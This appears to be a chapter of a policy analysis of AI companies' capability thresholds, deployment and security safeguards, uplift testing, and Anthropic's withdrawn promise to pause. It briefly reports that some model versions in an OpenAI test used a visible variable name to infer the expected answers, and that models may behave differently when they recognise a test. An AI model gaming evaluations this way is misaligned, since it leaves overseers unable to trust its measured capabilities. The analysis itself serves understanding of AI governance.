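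The developer then needs tests that show how close a model is to the threshold, and two kinds of safeguard. Deployment safeguards stop users from obtaining the dangerous advice. Developers already train models to refuse such requests, but users can often get round the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that makes the model break its rules. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying the weights. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses, so even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not help after a theft. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot provide both kinds of safeguard should not release the model or even store it.

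Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, adds criteria for choosing thresholds. The danger should carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. The safeguards should also be difficult to provide, because a developer can install an easy one as soon as the risk seems plausible, without waiting for a trigger. Karnofsky leaves out dangers that society could contain after the first incidents. If a model made fraud easier, for example, banks could improve their detection before the losses became enormous, but a biological attack might do most of its damage before anyone could adapt.

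### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each level is a set of deployment and security safeguards, named after the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous organisms. Until May 2025 all of Anthropic's models ran under ASL-2, which includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

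According to Anthropic, the policy requires the higher standard even without proof that a model can do this, if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below the threshold. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below it, but also noticed some improvement on weapons-related tests. It decided to release its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not test results required it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did this because it wanted the safeguards working before it needed them and expected to find faults that would take time to fix.

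The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 but could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 while it continued testing. It reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that standard was enough. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because that model's gains were more modest.

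Under this rule, a reluctant developer cannot delay the safeguards by asking for more tests, because the safeguards apply while testing continues. The developer still decides how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger, and that decision gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a different threshold, for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

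Option theory supports acting before the danger is confirmed in a case like this. In the earlier worked example, regulation cost 20 and prevented 180 of harm if the danger was real, so it was worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeded 11 per cent. Waiting for more evidence is attractive mainly when acting is hard to undo. Anthropic can switch off a filter that proves unnecessary, but if its model weights are stolen while it waits to improve security, it cannot get them back.

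### The safeguards and their cost

The main new deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Specialists had told Anthropic that an attacker would mostly need help with long processes, over many conversations. The company therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many requests, and did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up.

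Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers against new attacks. It also allowed exemptions for organisations it had vetted, because legitimate biologists sometimes need the same information as an attacker.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the model weights has to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. The company also began limiting how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that, with a low enough limit, a thief would need a long time to copy them and would probably be noticed.

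Anthropic had paid some of the cost in advance, as a premium, through research on classifiers and security staff. By the time of the release, 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 per cent that the standard had anticipated. Exercising the commitment added running costs, because the classifiers use what Anthropic described as a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. These costs are small compared with the loss from shelving a finished model. The episode is therefore good evidence that Anthropic would pay for safeguards, but little evidence about whether it would have given up a product. Its promise to pause, withdrawn in February 2026, would have required that if the safeguards had not been ready.

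Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the safeguards met the standard. ASL-3 requires protection "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse but specifies no testing procedure or pass mark. Anthropic wrote the requirement, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic said it had remedies.

Anthropic warns in a footnote to its standard that a developer that publishes its model's weights may find the tests difficult or impossible to pass, because users can remove safeguards by training the model further. Commitments by companies that keep their weights private will therefore give much less protection once someone publishes an equally capable model.

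### Late changes to the standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a foreign state had compromised. The new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defined as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

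Anthropic called this a minor revision. Whether it was minor depends on how many employees can request access, which outsiders do not know. If the number is large, the change also weakens protection against criminals outside the company, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. A developer that revises its criteria while a particular model is waiting for release invites the suspicion that it would have failed the older standard, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic would have. Adner and Levinthal advise fixing the criteria in advance to prevent this.

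Anthropic had also changed an older promise. Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, pointed out that the 2023 policy had committed the company to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. By May 2025 the policy contained capability thresholds for the next level, but not the detailed warning tests included in the original commitment. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its policy at any time, saying that the board must approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to account. That procedure prevents casual edits but doesn't give anyone outside the company a veto.

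### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition, but treated it as High as a precaution. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product classified as High for biological risk.

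OpenAI's reasoning addresses a weakness of thresholds. A developer that judges each small improvement separately can always dismiss it as too minor to matter, even when several together have taken a model past the threshold. OpenAI's previous models had already been close to High, and ChatGPT agent was only slightly better. OpenAI gave the same precautionary explanation for GPT-5, and in August 2026 it was still treating its new GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as good practice for other developers.

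Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds an earlier stage by setting an alert threshold below each "critical capability level". The threshold is meant to flag a model if it or a successor might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model, released on 1 August, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and meanwhile added filters, monitoring for misuse and procedures for closing abusive accounts. Its security already met the level the framework required. Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9 per cent lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions safely, but that test covered content safety in general, not only the new safeguards.

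| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
| Threshold | Significant help with weapons for people with a basic technical education | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm | Significant help for a low-resourced attacker, with a substantial increase in ability to cause mass casualties |
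| Finding | Could not rule it out | No definitive evidence, but earlier models were already close | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided |
| Response | ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards for High | Additional safeguards as a precaution |

The three companies have classified their models differently. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, told Axios in July 2026 that the company had still not found a model at the critical level and would not launch one without appropriate safeguards (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). By then OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High for a year. The companies' models may differ in ability, but their definitions also leave plenty of room for disagreement, because each depends on an unquantified word such as "significantly" or "meaningfully".

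### What testers can measure

All these definitions refer to uplift, the improvement in a person's chance of success from using the model. Let p₀ be the chance of success with only the internet and other ordinary resources, and p₁ the chance with the model as well. Uplift can mean the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀, and the two can give very different impressions. Doubling a novice's chance from 10 to 20 per cent is far more dangerous than tripling it from one in a million to three in a million, which adds almost no risk per person. The total risk also depends on how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical evidence.

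Nobody can measure uplift directly, since that would mean asking people to make and release a weapon. Karnofsky describes several substitutes. The most informative is a laboratory study in which novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty. In another, a human expert plays a future model and answers novices' questions by text, which shows where they need most help. The quickest is to ask the model questions about biology and compare its answers with those of experts. Tests like this last one are proxies. These easier tasks can reassure testers about a weak model but provide little information about a strong one.

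Karnofsky therefore wants each threshold to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could run in practice. A model that passed might still be unable to help a real attacker, but the developer would have no practical way to show this and should assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's tests on ChatGPT agent show why easier tests stop being useful. On one set of virology questions, every model in the comparison beat the average human score, including GPT-4o, released the year before. On another, about mistakes in laboratory procedures, all the models scored below the median expert. On a third, about practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, they beat the 80th-percentile expert but fell short of the experts' consensus answers. Developers have no rule for combining such results into a decision.

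OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. The specialists worried most about a resourceful, persistent beginner, but a few hours with a model cannot show how well such a person would do.

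Studies of whether AI helps novices with biology tasks have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants answered questions and wrote programs. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. But making a biological weapon also requires laboratory work, and a laboratory trial the previous summer found a much weaker effect.

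### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that modelled parts of the work of producing a virus, using harmless stand-ins. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with the safety classifiers off. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

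The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

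The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, which left little data for comparing the groups. If AI had doubled the odds of completion, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, to a rate of about 17 per cent, more than a quarter of the time. The result makes it unlikely that AI gave most novices the abilities of a trained biologist, but a moderate and still worrying effect remains possible.

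The models in the trial included the Claude Opus 4 series, so the result is also relevant to whether Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 was a false trigger. It suggests that the models gave modest help. But eight weeks is a short time for a determined attacker, and the participants may not have got the most out of the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. The trial also made some things easier than in reality by supplying the equipment and simplifying certain tasks. Most importantly, Anthropic's definition leaves unclear whether multiplying a small chance of success by 1.4 counts as significant help, and Hong and colleagues note that specialists have no agreed answer either.

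Whether later models would help more depends partly on why the AI made so little difference in this trial. The models often gave wrong details in a task that required precision, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual technique is easier to learn by watching. If practical skill was the main obstacle, better written advice may add less. The trial offers some support for both explanations but cannot distinguish between them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models, especially once developers add better tools and users learn to ask better questions.

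A trial of this kind is also too slow to serve as a trigger. This one ended in August 2025 and its results were published in February 2026, by which time all three developers had released newer models. Few companies would hold a model back for eight months to repeat the trial. Regular trials could still help by showing which quick-test scores correlate with success in a laboratory, and by checking experts' forecasts. For this trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it, both much too high.

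Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones because testers can set a model the dangerous task itself in a controlled setting, while biologists have no comparably direct test that would be safe to run. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the same kind of trigger that Anthropic had used for biology. Within weeks it concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level. During one test, Astra had found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

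### Thresholds in late 2026

For the strongest models, attention has since moved to higher thresholds. Anthropic now has a lower threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon and a higher one for novel types, whose definition it revised in May 2026. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the more advanced Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The lower threshold now works almost like a standing rule for the company's leading models, because any stronger successor will very likely need the safeguards too.

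OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar change. Tests for the High level are becoming less able to distinguish between models. Astra scored 48 per cent on one of them, above the 36 per cent that marks the 80th percentile of experts, and OpenAI is considering retiring that test. The company now relies on four tests for Critical biological capability, three of them new, in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four.

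How reassuring this is depends on where OpenAI put the thresholds. It called setting them for the three new tests "difficult", and relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the three tests where a higher score is better, Astra's best results were between 60 and 88 per cent of the threshold, but nobody knows how much danger a given score represents. OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, the testers had left a variable name visible, and some versions of the model used it to work out how many correct answers to expect. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, which makes any such test less reliable as a trigger.

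Tests of this kind would also probably not give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability, because early warnings depend on fairly gradual progress. For example, Google DeepMind's alert threshold gives no advance notice if a single new model passes both the alert level and the critical level.

Anthropic acknowledged a related problem when it revised its policy in October 2024. The first version had called for a safety margin that would hold even if the company scaled up its models sixfold, but Anthropic found it could not predict such margins with confidence. It relied on rough forecasts instead, and thought the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly. The revision also extended the time between tests from three months to six.

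Tests on a finished model could still reveal a sudden jump in capability before the public had access to it. But the weights would already exist by then, and a developer that had put off its security work would need months to protect them from theft.

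## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised that if it finished a model before the safeguards were ready, it would wait for them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it ever had to keep it. Most of the reasons it gave would apply to any company that makes an if-then commitment on its own.

### The promise and its escape clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety standard they required. It later described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The promise covered training as well as release because thieves can steal a model before its release.

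The promise always had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares the clause's wording across versions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to prevent it. The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent safeguards passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

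The 2024 clause covered ordinary competition, whereas the 2023 clause was for something close to a war. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since 2023, with thresholds and safeguards so varied that Anthropic could probably have found a rival whose measures were not equivalent to its own. It would also have had to judge a competitor's unreleased models from outside. From October 2024, Anthropic was promising to pause only while its rivals were about as careful as it was. But it put the exception in a footnote, and many people took the promise to be binding.

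### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general duty to pause |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards, whatever rivals do |
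| Security against theft by states | A requirement at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the industry |
| AI research | One threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, another for dramatic acceleration | A single threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| Publications | Reports on individual models | Regular Risk Reports and a Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then match their precautions before continuing.

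Neither situation is likely to occur often. US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A single careless competitor would rule out the second situation. The promise also covers only "highly capable" models, defined as those that could greatly accelerate research. Even in these two situations, Anthropic would not have to wait if its model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but could not speed up research to that degree.

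Anthropic's unconditional commitments are more modest. It will maintain its existing ASL-3 safeguards and extend them to the most likely routes to novel weapons. Once a model reaches the AI research threshold, it will pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI systems to search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic will also make a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

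Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. The company uses them to assess the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals create the same danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, and its own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets those conditions. In April 2026 the company gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewer.

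Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined.

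### Security and the AI research threshold

Version 3.0 weakens two of Anthropic's future obligations in particular. One is the security of model weights, which RAND, an American research institute, ranks on a scale from SL1 to SL5. Anthropic's old standard for its next tier corresponded to SL4, which would protect against theft by state-level attackers, but that level is now only a recommendation. Anthropic justified the change partly by arguing that one company cannot meet the highest requirements alone, and quoted RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". The quotation does not explain why Anthropic also stopped promising SL4.

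The older policy also had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks after Anthropic had decided, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. As with the security standard in May 2025, Anthropic relaxed a criterion just as it was becoming difficult to satisfy. In its defence, Anthropic had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most advanced models, which include much of what the affirmative case would have covered.

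The remaining threshold in version 3.0 is a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. In April Anthropic confirmed that it meant the rate of progress. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current on 2 December, gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean two such steps in one year, an 81-fold improvement. A model also meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost.

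In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. As ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This estimate does not quite match Anthropic's threshold, which concerns progress in capabilities as a whole and compares it with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Even if a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to stop only if it had a clear lead or every comparable rival had strong safeguards.

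### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advanced, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

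A small game shows when this reasoning holds. Two developers, A and B, have each built a model but haven't finished its safeguards. They share a market worth 10. If both pause or both continue, each earns 5. If only one continues, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. Releasing an unsafe model also brings expected losses from accidents and public anger, which fall on both developers whoever is to blame. Suppose each loses 4 if one continues and 5 if both do. The second unsafe model adds little because the first has already created most of the danger.

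| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses, but by continuing if B continues. A promise by A to pause for as long as B does is therefore credible, while an unconditional promise to pause is not, because A would have reason to break it if B continued.

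A also has to be fairly sure that B will pause. If B pauses with probability x, pausing is worth 7x − 2 to A on average and continuing is worth 4x, so A should pause only if x is above two thirds. It is harder to be that sure with more rivals. If there are four, each independently 90 per cent likely to pause, the chance that all of them do is only about 66 per cent, which is just too low for A to pause if a single defector does as much damage as B would.

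The result depends on the size of the losses. If each firm loses only 2 when one continues and 3 when both do, A does better by continuing even if B pauses, with a payoff of 6 instead of 5. The conditional promise is then no more credible than the unconditional one, unless breaking it would lower A's payoff by more than 1 through a fine or a damaged reputation. If the losses are 4 and 8, so that the second unsafe model adds as much danger as the first, A does best to pause whatever B does, and even an unconditional promise is credible.

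Anthropic's argument thus depends on its own model adding little to a danger that rivals have already created. That is plausible for misuse, since a terrorist needs only one capable and poorly guarded model, but less plausible for loss of control, since each model that might escape its developer's control adds another chance of disaster. The firms in the game also count only their own losses, and a second model that causes each of them a loss of 1 may cause everyone else a far larger loss.

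The game also shows why the default matters. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic would pause unless a rival had gone ahead. Under version 3.0, it continues unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are safe or far behind. With complete information, the two rules would often lead to the same decision. Without it, two firms that pause by default get 5 each, while two that wait for proof of the other's restraint get nothing, although neither has broken its word. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a similar spiral, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

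In practice, a pause may also change what others do. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign of serious danger and might have prompted the collective action that the company says is missing. The case for version 3.0 is therefore strongest if the pause would be long and rivals would ignore it. It is a weak argument against holding back one model for a few months.

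### The incentive not to declare a threshold

Williams and Freund report a second justification. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Suppose a developer expects to lose 10 if it fails to declare a dangerous model. If it loses 1 by declaring, because the filters already exist, it should declare once the probability of danger exceeds 10 per cent. If it loses 8 by declaring, because it must withhold the model, it should wait until the probability reaches 80 per cent. Current tests of biological capability can rarely provide that much certainty, so a developer will add a filter as a precaution but will hardly ever withhold a product.

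This diagnosis is good and fits what happened in 2025, when three developers adopted manageable safeguards without proof that they needed them. It does not show that dropping the pause was the right remedy. Anthropic reduced the loss from declaring, but other approaches could let outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold or punish concealment. If a fine raised the loss from hiding a dangerous model from 10 to 80, a developer facing a loss of 8 from a pause would again declare at a 10 per cent probability that its model was dangerous. Such a fine would need a law, because a company cannot easily fine itself.

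Version 3.0 keeps some of the incentive to play down danger, since declaring a model highly capable can lead to outside review and, in the two situations described above, to a delay. Anthropic has another reason to play down danger because it may justify going ahead by arguing that its own model adds little to the risk from others. Williams and Freund consider this temptation a fault of the old escape clause. The Risk Reports do not remove it, but they make the argument public and subject to the board's approval.

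Anthropic also justified the withdrawal by saying that governments had moved slowly and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible without collective action. But a promise to pause matters most when a developer cannot provide the safeguards, because a developer that always has them ready in time never needs to pause. By withdrawing the promise because the safeguards were too hard, Anthropic admitted that it would not have carried out the most demanding part of its commitment. In terms of the opening worked example, the probability of exercise had been much lower than the wording suggested.

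### Honest revision or broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the third option, and say they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

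They also value the Risk Reports, because no other leading developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they note that Anthropic has not weakened its existing safeguards. But the company, they add, still sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. They suggest it could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. They fear that other developers will follow Anthropic in withdrawing commitments without publishing similar reports.

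Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it. In a blog post that Williams and Freund quote, Karnofsky says the biggest change in the new version is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Karnofsky also stresses how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards took, and says that strong enough regulation "isn't looking likely". In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky had already recommended an escape clause, so the concern about competitors is not new.

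Critics reply that the commitment was stronger than "implied" suggests, and the 2023 policy did contain the words "commit to pause". Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and it changed the promise by publishing a new version rather than ignoring the old one, so formally it did not break the promise. But people who joined or supported the company because they believed the promise have a fair complaint. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic did not correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

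On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, renewed the complaint in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center's announcement specifically mentions the dropped commitment to pause. The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI development to go faster. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

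It is only partly fair to say that Anthropic dropped its best-known promise "quietly". The company published the new policy with a long explanation on the day it took effect. But the announcement does not contain the word "pause", and a reader could finish it without realising that the promise was gone.

Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company is encouraging others to race on capabilities as well as on safety, and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed.

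Williams and Freund make the more practical criticism that if no company can pause alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei's essay does propose such rules, including "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety. That is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew, but it would legally bind every developer, and in the game it would work like the fine. It is less certain whether Anthropic will fight for it. In October, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

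### OpenAI's clause and the Seoul pledge

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment adds little to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

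This trigger is easier to check than Anthropic's was in 2024, because a release is a public event, unlike being "on track" to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also announce the change, which lets outsiders dispute it. But if the rival has hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could remain stricter than the rival, as required, and still expose the public to a serious risk.

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, had earlier signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish a safety framework. In the extreme case, they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, and the promise made no exception for competitors.

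All sixteen companies signed the Seoul pledge at once, which might have solved the problem of one company pausing alone. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could avoid having to stop by setting them high or by counting only the risk its model added to that from other companies' models. The pledge also had no inspector or penalty, and nothing in it gave a company reason to be two-thirds sure that its rivals would stop. Important competitors such as DeepSeek had not signed.

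Version 3.0 is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording. Anthropic now allows itself to go ahead when it believes the industry is creating high risk, on the ground that its own contribution is small. If "intolerable" refers to the total danger from a model, the signatories promised not to do this. Anthropic could reply that a threshold may take rivals into account, but the pledge would then restrain a company least when the whole industry is being reckless.

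Companies have abandoned other voluntary limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Delays that no rule required

No developer appears to have stopped training or deploying a model because its safety framework required it to. Companies have delayed or restricted models for other reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair software vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar tool. This precaution was costly, but it cannot have fulfilled a commitment to pause, because version 3.0 has no threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic also continued to use and develop the model. A restricted release limits how many people could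 misuse a model, but does not reduce the risk that someone steals it or that it misbehaves inside the company.

Anthropic came closest to a pause nine months after it withdrew the promise. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

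Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of that lead.

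This counts against the idea that a lone company can never afford to slow down. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs. It also fits the definition of a real option better than the old promise did. Since April the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in November it used that right without being obliged to. The drawback for outsiders is that a company free to choose when to stop and resume will probably do so when the losses are bearable, whereas the 2023 promise was meant for occasions when they were not.

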